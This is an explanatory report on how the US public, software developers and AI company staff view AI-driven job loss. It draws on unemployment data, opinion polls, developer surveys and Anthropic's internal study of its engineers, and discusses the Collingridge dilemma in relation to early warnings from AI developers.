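# Fear of AI Job Loss Among the Public and Technology Workers, and How AI Developers Talk About Effects Not Yet Visible

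## What is feared, and why it is hard to talk about before it happens

Many people, including some who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies, expect AI to eliminate jobs on a large scale. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4.0 percent, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

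The US labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, numbered 170.7 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Amodei's range would put 17 to 34 million of them out of work, compared with the 7.1 million who were unemployed that month.

Amodei's five-year prediction runs until May 2030, so the low rate does not refute it. But anyone who shares his expectation is talking about something listeners cannot see, and the listeners are hearing it from a company that sells AI. Some of the disagreement also arises because people mean different things by a job, losing a job, and a prediction.

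### Jobs, tasks and exposure

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and the US Labor Department's occupation database, O*NET OnLine, is organized the same way. Its *Computer Programmers* entry lists writing programs, correcting errors, and revising old programs to run better or meet new needs. Another careers listing, also titled *Computer Programmers*, includes trial runs, documentation, and asking managers and engineers what a program is supposed to do.

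Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. A junior programmer might spend one day a week on each of five tasks: writing code, testing it, documenting it, correcting errors, and agreeing with colleagues on what the program is for. If AI can do the first three, the job's exposure is 60 percent. Exposure based on what people use AI for can be lower, since AI may be able to do a task for years before many workplaces hand it over. In nursing, AI can help with the patient records that appear in Cleveland State Community College's *registered nurses* task list, but giving patients medicine and watching for a reaction requires a person, or a very capable robot, at the bedside.

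Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person do it faster or better. A programmer who describes a program and gets it back finished has automated the writing, while one who types the code and accepts suggestions along the way has augmented it. Anthropic's data in 2025 showed people using its models mainly for augmentation, but Amodei told Axios that companies would shift towards automation, perhaps within a couple of years.

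Displacement, by contrast, happens to a worker, who loses a job or never gets hired because AI does the work. High exposure does not determine whether this will happen. In the example, each programmer's weekly output now takes two days of human work instead of five. An employer with five programmers could produce the same amount of software with two of them and let three go, or keep all five and produce two and a half times as much. The choice depends largely on whether customers want that much more software, which exposure does not measure. The same arithmetic applies if AI only speeds people up, so augmenting one worker can lead to displacing another.

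The arithmetic is also too simple, because somebody has to check what the AI produced and the remaining tasks may expand. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a July 2026 essay that no occupation in the Labor Department's database had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needed people to direct the systems and catch their errors (described in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*).

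Change that arrives task by task is harder to notice than a factory closing. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that acts through robots and other machines, argues that earlier automation replaced whole jobs or stages of production, while embodied AI replaces tasks within jobs, and that its disruption is less visible.

### Four things that "AI will take jobs" can mean

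The most familiar meaning of AI job loss is layoffs. These are fairly easy to see because an employer has to tell the people it lays off. In 2025 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs, 5 percent of its staff, and cited AI "reshaping every industry" among its reasons. But a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its real one, since it may prefer to talk about new technology rather than costs.

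Employers can also hire fewer people. Axios described a sequence in which companies stop opening posts and refilling vacant ones, and only later replace existing staff. Before approving a post, Axios already asked its own managers to explain why AI would not be doing the job. Nobody is dismissed when a company hires less, and a graduate who cannot find work has no way of knowing whether AI was the cause. McCrory sees no significant effect on the labor market as a whole but does report weaker hiring of young workers in highly exposed occupations. Losing junior posts may also do slower damage, because people learn a profession in them.

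People also fear lower pay. Workers can keep their jobs but lose bargaining power if their employer knows that AI, or a less skilled person using it, could do most of the work. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or earn very little. Pay could instead rise for people whose remaining tasks become more valuable, so we can't tell from exposure to AI alone whether wages will rise or fall either.

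Finally, a person may keep the job and the salary but lose the part of the work that made it worth doing. For example, a programmer who likes writing code may now spend the day checking code that AI wrote. Official statistics on jobs and pay would show no change, but the loss is real, and it is what some people mean when they say that AI is taking their job.

Two people can disagree about whether AI is taking jobs and both be right, if one is thinking of layoffs and the other of entry-level jobs that were never offered.

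### What the unemployment rate counts

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People who expect to be recalled from a temporary layoff do not need to have looked. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force. For October 2026 that was 7.07 million divided by 170.7 million, or 4.1 percent.

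Anyone who does any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. A programmer who loses a well-paid job and drives a taxi for a few hours that week still counts as employed. In October, the employed included 4.8 million people who were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find a full-time job.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who want a job but are not looking or could not start one. In October there were 6.0 million of them, including 448,000 "discouraged workers", who had searched within the past year but stopped because they believed there was no work for them. Counting all 6.0 million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7.4 percent, so the figure depends heavily on the definition. The higher rate is not a sign of hidden damage from AI, since some people are always in this position and their number barely changed that month.

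Because of these rules, the unemployment rate can fall without anybody finding work. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote in *A weakening labor market* that the rate fell in November for the "wrong" reasons, as workers left the labor force. The economist Guy Berger disagrees. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), he argues that the labor force is probably not shrinking and that analysts were mistaken to discount the fall.

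Half a million more unemployed people would be a disaster for a single profession, but would raise the national unemployment rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, roughly as much as it moved between March and November 2026. A rate of 4.0 percent is therefore strong evidence that mass unemployment has not arrived, but much weaker evidence about hiring in particular occupations, and almost no evidence about pay or the quality of work.

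### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. A scenario describes in detail what follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. "If AI can do every task in an accounting firm by 2028, the firm will need a tenth of its staff" is a scenario, and its reasoning could be sound even if AI can't do those tasks by 2028. Events can show a forecast to be wrong, but a critic of a scenario has to challenge its reasoning or its assumptions.

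Amodei's 2025 warning falls between the two. It includes numbers and a time period, as a forecast should, but gives no probability for what "could" happen, so unemployment of 5 percent in 2030 would not strictly contradict it. In the same interview, Amodei imagined a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job, which Axios called "one very possible scenario". Readers cannot tell whether he meant a one-in-ten risk or the most likely outcome, and those call for quite different preparations.

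McCrory came closer to a forecast in July 2026, when he said he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least because of AI. That can be checked after a year, but he gave no number for "noticeably", and checking it requires some way to separate AI's effect from other causes of unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory also allowed for a scenario in which AI begins to automate innovation itself. In that case, standard economic models permit something like a "singularity", meaning growth that speeds up without limit.

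### Speaking early or waiting for proof

An AI company that expects large job losses has no visible proof if it warns the public now. Amodei told Axios that critics respond to such warnings by saying the company is just hyping its product. He thinks they should ask themselves what happens if the warning is right. If the company waits until the losses show in the statistics, people may have no time left to choose another career, and governments may have no time left to set up support.

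David Collingridge, a technology policy scholar, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. Early on they don't know enough to justify changing it, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen their effect on the air. Today the harm is plain, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. The problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and writers on AI policy often pair it with the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate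 Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

By the time job losses are hard to reverse, firms might have reorganized around AI and gone years without training juniors, leaving few experienced people to hire back.

The comparison between AI and the early motor car is imperfect. Nobody in 1908 was warning about smog, but many people have already named job loss as a danger of AI, and the open questions are how much there will be and when. Croy makes a similar objection to Collingridge. He argues that knowledge of a technology's effects comes by degrees, and that the consequences of the electric car were far easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the motor car had been in 1908. AI developers now have partial knowledge of this kind, from measures of how exposed jobs are to AI and records of how customers use their models,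 but it falls well short of proof.

Collingridge believed that early prediction fails, so his answer to the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep options open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, say later writers have neglected this advice. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paid job, seems a fair example, since it pays out little if the losses never come. Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. If that is right, and it seems hard to deny, governments and workers cannot prepare sensibly without hearing from the people best placed to guess what is coming. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes exploring several possible futures for a technology as early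 as possible, which comes close to asking for scenarios.

People disagree over what AI developers should say about job losses. Some think developers who expect large losses should warn early and loudly, because if they wait for proof, the warning will come too late to help. Others want developers to stop overclaiming, because they think talk of mass unemployment goes beyond the evidence and is itself harmful. A more restrictive view is that developers should publish only measurements and scenarios whose assumptions anyone can inspect.

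The argument has moved quickly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its much stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his optimistic essay *The Intelligence Age* that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025 that his company would probably have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer that year, and Amodei's warning followed in May. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei renewed the warning in January 2026, softened it in May by stressing how automation could multiply each worker's output, and hardened it again in June. McCrory's essay, which found no material rise in unemployment from AI, came out in July. The November figure of 4.0 percent came out on December 4, 2026.

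## How worried the public is

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and the share who expect this was higher in 2026 than a year or two earlier. Only about three in ten workers fear for their current job. The wording of a poll question has little effect on answers about the country, but it can more than double the share of people who say they fear for their own jobs.

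### Jobs in the country as a whole

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults on June 22–28, 2026, asking whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 percent said fewer, up from 64 percent in August 2024, while 5 percent said more. The 2026 margin of error was 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the rise is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

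In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 79 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 10 years, up from 73 percent in 2025 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Pew's figure for 20 years is lower, even though almost anyone who expects fewer jobs in 10 years should also expect fewer in 20. The likely reason is that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14 percent chose it. If we exclude "not sure" answers, the share of Pew respondents who expected fewer jobs rose from 77 percent in 2024 to 83 percent in 2026.

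Other pollsters set no time limit. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, conducted March 19–23, on whether advances in AI were likely to increase or decrease the number of job opportunities, or make little difference. Seventy percent said decrease, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey that Elon University published in October, 83 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

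Across the four pollsters, 70 to 83 percent of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though the polls asked about different periods and defined the loss differently. None of the questions asked how large the loss would be. Someone who expects 1 percent fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who shares Amodei's fear of 20 percent unemployment. The polls are therefore good evidence that people expect a net loss of jobs from AI, but poor evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

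The Elon researchers asked about losses that unemployment figures don't measure. Sixty-eight percent of adults expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent life, and 62 percent expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling.

### One's own job

Gallup has asked US workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. The share who do was 13 percent in 2017 and recently rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year, according to Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. A Chinese-language item from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), reports that Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults on August 3–24, and that 33 percent of the workers worried about losing benefits, 24 percent about a layoff and 21 percent about a cut in hours or pay. Workers were about as worried about technology as about layoffs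 in general, and more worried about losing benefits.

The Gallup trend is based on small samples. The Columbian's *U.S. workers fear tech could take jobs* reported a sample of 491 workers in August 2023. With samples of about that size, chance could easily produce a five-point difference between two years. Gallup's seven-point rise is a bit more than that, and Quinnipiac found a similar rise when it named AI in the question. In its March poll, 30 percent of the 800 employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent in April 2025. Only 10 percent were very concerned, and 48 percent were not concerned at all.

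This was the second jump in Gallup's series. The first came between 2021 and 2023, when the share rose seven points after barely moving since 2017 (Marketplace, 2023). Lydia Saad of Gallup said at the time that the increase came almost exclusively from college graduates. Workers without degrees had always been more anxious. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first widely used machine that could obviously do some of a graduate's work.

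Small changes in wording make a large difference in these surveys. LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026) reports that 18 percent of workers told Gallup in February 2026 that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. That is well below the 27 percent who were worried in August. The two figures are compatible, because people often worry about things they think will probably not happen.

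A much larger share of workers say they could lose their job to AI than say they are concerned about it. The polling firm HarrisX and the training nonprofit Merit America surveyed 3,048 lower-wage workers online between October 28 and November 11, 2025. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* reported that 49 percent of them thought they could lose their job to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of workers from households with incomes under $50,000 were concerned about AI making their job obsolete. HarrisX grouped workers by their own pay instead of household income, but I doubt that accounts for the 19-point gap. The wording probably matters more, since it takes little for a worker to agree that something could happen.

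Asking about the whole household also raises the figure. Over six days in early June 2026, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 4,531 adults whether they worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent did and 37 percent did not. The question covers a spouse's job and a grown child's first job, and people without jobs of their own can also answer yes.

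The polling firm YouGov uses another version of the question. Twice a year, it asks working adults how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) tracks the answers from January 2021 to January 2026. A lifetime may mean 50 years or more for a worker of 25, and it may extend far past retirement for one of 64. Workers may also keep their jobs after some of their work is automated. The series is still useful because YouGov has asked the same question for long enough to show a trend, which few pollsters have done.

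### Why the two answers differ

The gap between 70 percent and 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll comes from one survey, in which the same interviewers asked both questions. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

The pattern is older than ChatGPT. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, published in March 2016 as *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, 65 percent of Americans thought that within 50 years robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work that humans did at the time. Yet 80 percent of workers thought their own job or profession would definitely or probably still exist in its current form. The pattern also isn't limited to automation. When CBS News asked about the job market in general in January 2026, most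 workers felt at least somewhat secure in their jobs, but Americans said by four to one that there were fewer good jobs near them than five years before. Even workers who felt secure tended to say there were fewer good jobs.

The gap between what people expect for the country and how they feel about their own situation grows when both questions ask about expectations. When Gallup asked workers what they expected to happen to their own jobs, the share was lower, at 18 percent.

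Some people may be deluding themselves, but the two answers are compatible. If AI removes one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs will have been right, and so will the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. Even more of today's workers could be safe if losses come mainly through employers hiring fewer people. Whether 30 percent is too few depends on how many jobs will go, which the questions about the country don't measure. Workers who use AI may also know something about its limits that others do not, but this does not seem to make them hopeful about the country. In the Elon survey, 80 percent of people who had used a chatbot in the past week expected a net loss of jobs, compared with 83 percent of all adults.

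The Elon survey also found a milder version of the same gap in how people expect to cope. Half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, and 40 percent were as confident that they would control their career path. But 52 percent of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

### Age, party and income

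Quinnipiac published both answers for each group, in percent:

| Group | Adults who expect AI to decrease job opportunities | Employed adults concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78 | 24 |
| Independents | 73 | 34 |
| Republicans | 61 | 26 |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 81 | 26 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71 | 34 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 67 | 25 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 66 | 35 |
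| Household income under $50,000 | 72 | 30 |
| $50,000–100,000 | 76 | 32 |
| $100,000–200,000 | 71 | 31 |
| Over $200,000 | 63 | 21 |

Many of the differences in the right-hand column could be due to chance, because a group of 200 workers in this poll would have a margin of error of about nine points.

Democrats are 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer job opportunities, but no more likely to be concerned about their own job. One explanation is that people express a political outlook when asked about the country, but think about their own work when asked about their own job. However, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans worried about someone in their household. Their sample was much larger, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People may answer for their household more as they answer for the country than as they answer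 for themselves.

Pessimism about jobs has risen most among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it went from 69 to 72 percent. On Gallup's 10-year question, pessimism among adults under 30 rose 13 points in a single year, to 75 percent, though it remained highest among people aged 45 to 59, at 84 percent. The share of young adults who told Pew that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited also rose, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026.

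Polls conflict on whether younger workers worry more about their own jobs. Gallup found that 34 percent of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about technology, against 19 percent of those aged 45 and over, whereas Quinnipiac's youngest workers were among the less concerned. Gallup's result is probably the safer guide because it compares two large groups. Both Gallup and Quinnipiac put this question only to people with jobs, so the figures on personal fear leave out the people whom a hiring slowdown hurts most. A graduate who blames AI for 200 unanswered applications, for example, can tell pollsters that opportunities are shrinking but is not counted in those figures.

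Income makes little difference below $200,000 a year. Above that, people are less worried on both counts, and 62 percent of them use AI at work, compared with 11 percent of workers in households under $50,000. Savings alone could explain why they worry less, so this is weak evidence that using AI reassures people. The type of work seems to matter more. Among white-collar workers, 32 percent were concerned about their own job, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers, which is roughly what we would expect if people have some sense of how exposed their work is. The gap between employed women (39 percent) and employed men (23 percent) was even wider. Reuters and Ipsos found little difference between men and women, perhaps because they asked about the household, and couples share that worry.

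### Experts and other countries

AI experts were much less pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs in Pew's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew surveyed about 1,000 US-based experts, found mostly through AI conferences. Thirty-nine percent of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public. Seventy-three percent of the experts thought AI would be good for how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public.

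The public is not necessarily wrong where it disagrees with the experts, because people who build AI may not know much about labor markets, and many of them have a stake in its success. The experts also answered in 2024, before Amodei's warning and before AI agents could finish a day's programming work on their own. The public has moved seven points towards pessimism since then, and the experts' views may have changed too.

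There is little evidence from outside the US based on comparable questions about job loss. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) reports on a survey of workers in several countries by the testing nonprofit ETS, in which 54 percent of US workers felt underprepared for the jobs of the coming decade, compared with 49 percent globally. Feeling underprepared is different from expecting to lose a job, but the small gap suggests that the unease is not limited to Americans. US workers were somewhat less likely to be developing new skills, at 71 percent compared with 77 percent globally.

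### Strength of feeling and what people do

In another Pew survey, of 5,062 adults on September 28–October 4, 2026, 48 percent were very concerned that people who want to work cannot find jobs (Nadeem, 2026, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*). That was the highest figure in the series, up from 27 percent in July 2022, according to Brown and Rothschild (2026) in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*. Yet new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, a level rarely seen since the 1960s.

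People may still be judging the job market correctly. Layoffs are rare, but hiring is weak, and Americans surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in September put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing theirs at only 46 percent. Pew did not mention AI in its question, and the steepest rise, from 31 to 40 percent, came between January and September 2024. Weak hiring, whatever its cause, explains that rise at least as well as fear of AI does.

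More people are very concerned about living expenses than about AI. In a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49 percent of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 69 percent for the cost of healthcare, 66 percent for the price of food and consumer goods, and 64 percent for housing. That month Pew also asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Fifteen percent said the cost of living, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026). Ranking concerns is a better way to measure how much a fear matters than asking a yes-or-no question, because respondents can agree that AI is worrying without weighing it against other problems.

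It is even harder to learn from a poll what people do about the fear. In the HarrisX survey, 86 percent of lower-wage workers said they would take part in free training, and 70 percent said they would halt work on any AI capable of eliminating large numbers of jobs, but answering did not require them to give up any time or a useful tool. Better evidence would come from records of behavior, such as which degrees students choose and whether workers in exposed occupations save more, retrain, or stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. Even those records would not show whether the fear came from AI companies' warnings or from a year of looking for work.

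## What software developers and AI company staff say about their own jobs

Roughly three in ten US workers fear for their job, but polls of the whole workforce reach few people whose work AI already does, such as software developers. Most developers who answered surveys in 2025 and 2026 did not expect AI to take their job, though the share who were worried ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on the question and who answered it. At Anthropic, which makes a tool that many software developers now use, some employees were optimistic about the short term but expected to become irrelevant in the long term.

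### How many are worried

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked users in its 2025 annual survey whether they believed AI was a threat to their current job. Of the 36,000 who answered, 64 percent said no, 15 percent said yes and 21 percent were not sure (Stack Overflow, 2025). A year earlier, 68 percent had said no.

Fifteen percent of Stack Overflow's respondents saw AI as a threat to their jobs, which is low for a group this exposed to it. In April 2025, 21 percent of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The comparison is rough because only about 15 percent of Stack Overflow's respondents were in the US, and some who were slightly concerned probably answered "not sure." Even so, there is little sign of panic in either survey.

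In Stack Overflow (2026), 33 percent of respondents said they were unhappy in their job, up from 28 percent a year earlier, while 62 percent viewed AI tools favorably. The five-point rise could reflect a different mix of respondents, because the number taking part fell from about 49,000 to 30,903.

Web developers sound more alarmed. Nearly half of the 7,258 respondents to the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey feared losing their job to AI, according to the security news site CyberMaterial. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that job loss was also the general AI risk that worried respondents most. Sacha Greif, who published the survey, adds that AI tools wrote 54 percent of respondents' code, up from 28 percent in 2025.

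Part of the gap between 15 percent and nearly half must come from wording. Respondents to Greif's survey were asked whether AI tools are a threat to "my job security", which is easier to agree with than a threat to one's current job. Part may also come from a real increase in worry, because AI went from writing about a quarter of these people's code to writing more than half. Separating the two effects would require asking the same people both questions.

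For Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), 5,334 software developers estimated between July and September 2026 how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. The question did not mention AI. Twenty-six percent thought it likely, 50 percent thought it unlikely, and the rest gave even odds. A quarter of respondents had been laid off at some point, and nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months.

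The calmest answers came from Python Software Verband's *AI Isn't Replacing Developers, It's Reshaping Their Work* (2026). The association, which runs a German conference on the programming language Python, surveyed 383 software developers, data scientists and AI engineers in June 2026. None saw their own job as immediately at risk. If nearly one in ten software developers lost a job in nine months, a random sample of 383 should include a few who expected to lose theirs, so either this community is unusually secure or respondents read "immediately" very narrowly. Nine in ten reported new tasks, most often checking AI output.

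In a large survey across several countries, Martin Krzywdzinski of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center found that most software developers were cautiously optimistic about their prospects, even though they expected AI to automate substantially more of their work within five years (*What do software developers think about the automation of their work and its limits?*, 2026). These beliefs are easier to reconcile if Krzywdzinski is right that, as automation increases, the remaining tasks become less standardized and still require people to solve problems and work with each other. Developers in already highly automated workplaces were significantly more worried about their future job security.

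### Inside Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them in depth, and studied how staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 percent more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work, and most checked what Claude did even though they used it constantly.

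These are estimates from memory, and the nonprofit METR has shown that experienced software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The delegation figure is also coarse. Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* choose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone who delegates nothing gives the same answer as someone who delegates a fifth of the job.

In interviews, staff said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, dull, or simple but outside their own specialty, as well as throwaway code that didn't need to be good. They tended to keep tasks that would take them less than ten minutes, because explaining the task would take as long as doing it. They also kept work that relied on unwritten knowledge of their team's code and, above all, high-level design and decisions they described as matters of "taste".

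On average, staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Delegating it therefore spared them a good deal of drudgery, but they might have enjoyed the other 56 percent. One engineer said that the more exciting a task was, the less inclined they were to use Claude. Employees can make that choice only as long as their employer accepts the slower method.

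Anthropic's staff were already starting to delegate work they had kept for themselves. Over six months, design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent of Claude Code use, and building new features rose from 14 to 37 percent. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now several generations old. AI writes much more code for web developers than it did in 2025, so Anthropic's staff probably keep less work for themselves today.

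Staff also estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Examples included dashboards, small fixes to untidy code, and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand. In these cases AI added output without taking over work a person would have done.

Staff expressed different feelings about their own future. One was optimistic for now but said "in the long term I think AI will end up doing everything", and expected to become irrelevant along with many other people. Some found it "hard to say" what their role would be in a few years, and some wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job. Interviews like these show the range of feeling in a workplace, but not how common each feeling is.

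Anthropic was asking its own staff about its own product and recruited them through internal channels and direct approaches, so enthusiasts may have been quicker to reply. It also acknowledges that its engineers get early access to the best tools and work in a relatively stable field. These advantages would make its staff more cheerful than software developers elsewhere, which makes their gloomy remarks more significant.

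### What the worry is about

Many software developers worry partly about losing their craft. At Anthropic, one engineer said they missed parts of writing code, and others feared their deeper skills would atrophy because it is hard to make time to learn something when AI produces a finished result so quickly. These skills matter for job security as well as enjoyment, because humans are still needed to check AI's work, and engineers who stop practicing may lose the ability to do it. A security engineer described Claude proposing a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, which only someone experienced would have recognized as a problem.

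The same concern appears outside AI companies. Software developers surveyed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, had fears that centered on losing control, and they cared about preserving their sense of professional competence (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The survey had 24,534 respondents (*State of Developer Ecosystem Report*, 2025).

Devographics asked about state of mind for the first time in 2026. Of the 4,484 people who answered, 66 percent had recently felt less motivated at work, 60 percent had felt more cynical, and 51 percent had trouble focusing on tasks they used to enjoy. About a fifth of respondents skipped the question, perhaps because none of the listed problems applied to them. If so, 54 percent of all respondents had felt less motivated. AI is one of several possible causes. The survey also found that 62 percent had suffered burnout at some point in their career,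 the same as the year before, though a career-long figure would be slow to reflect a bad year.

Another worry is the loss of bargaining power. A software developer told Anthropic's interviewers that project managers began assigning harder and harder problems once AI arrived. A commenter on Greif's survey argued that AI does not have to be able to do your job for you to lose it, so long as your boss thinks it can. Workers also face more competition from people who could not previously do the work. One Claude user said happily, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer", meaning someone who can build every part of an application.

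Some software developers have responded by working for themselves. The share of Stack Overflow survey respondents who work alone rose from 3.9 percent in 2025 to 10.5 percent in 2026. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, suggested that AI agents make this easier because each person becomes something like a manager of agents. But others may be freelancing because nobody will hire them. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes developers advertising their availability on LinkedIn for months.

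Juniors worry about getting hired at all. One respondent to the web survey wrote that companies "will rather spend the money on AI than train employees". At Anthropic, a senior employee said that junior colleagues now asked them fewer questions, and that it was sad to need other people less. Another senior engineer thought the tools were making juniors more productive and more willing to take on bold projects. Any such gains go only to juniors who have been hired. They may learn faster, or at least do more, while losing some of the conversations through which seniors pass on judgment.

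The headline of Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* quotes an engineer as saying "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job", a remark about the speaker's own future. Guilt about other people's jobs does not appear among the study's key findings, though the company's chief executive warns of mass unemployment. Anthropic does say that its engineers are contributing to a change that affects other industries.

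Many software developers also report relief or pleasure. An Anthropic engineer who had thought they loved writing code decided that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". A colleague who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Others said Claude helped them stop procrastinating or let them try many ideas at once. Whether AI feels like a loss seems to depend partly on whether a person enjoyed writing code or mainly valued the result, which can differ even between people with the same job and the same job security.

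Some workers say they have already lost jobs to AI. One web survey respondent had to look for new work because "my job as designer and frontend dev got cancelled for AI". This is the respondent's own explanation, and the employer might have described it differently.

### Does worry rise with use?

The largest body of evidence comes from December 2025, when Anthropic used an automated interviewer to ask Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) analyzes the answers of 80,508 people, about one in five of whom voiced concern about economic displacement. SmarterX's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* lists unreliable AI answers as the most common worry, at 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent.

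Anthropic compared people's worries with their occupation's exposure, which it measures as the share of the occupation's tasks that people use Claude for. For each 10-percentage-point rise in exposure, the share of people who said AI was already replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers worried more than elementary school teachers.

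Similarly, the more AI had sped up people's work, the more likely they were to see a threat to their job. But people whom AI had slowed down were also more worried. They included artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them and still expected it to take their market.

Heavy AI use is more common in jobs that AI threatens, so these patterns do not establish that using AI makes people worry. Suppose 80 of 100 programmers and 20 of 100 teachers use AI heavily, and that 30 percent of the programmers and 10 percent of the teachers worry about their jobs, regardless of how much they use AI. The 100 heavy users would then include 24 worried programmers and 2 worried teachers, or 26 percent. The 100 light users would include 6 worried programmers and 8 worried teachers, or 14 percent. Heavy users would be almost twice as likely to worry, even though AI use had no effect.

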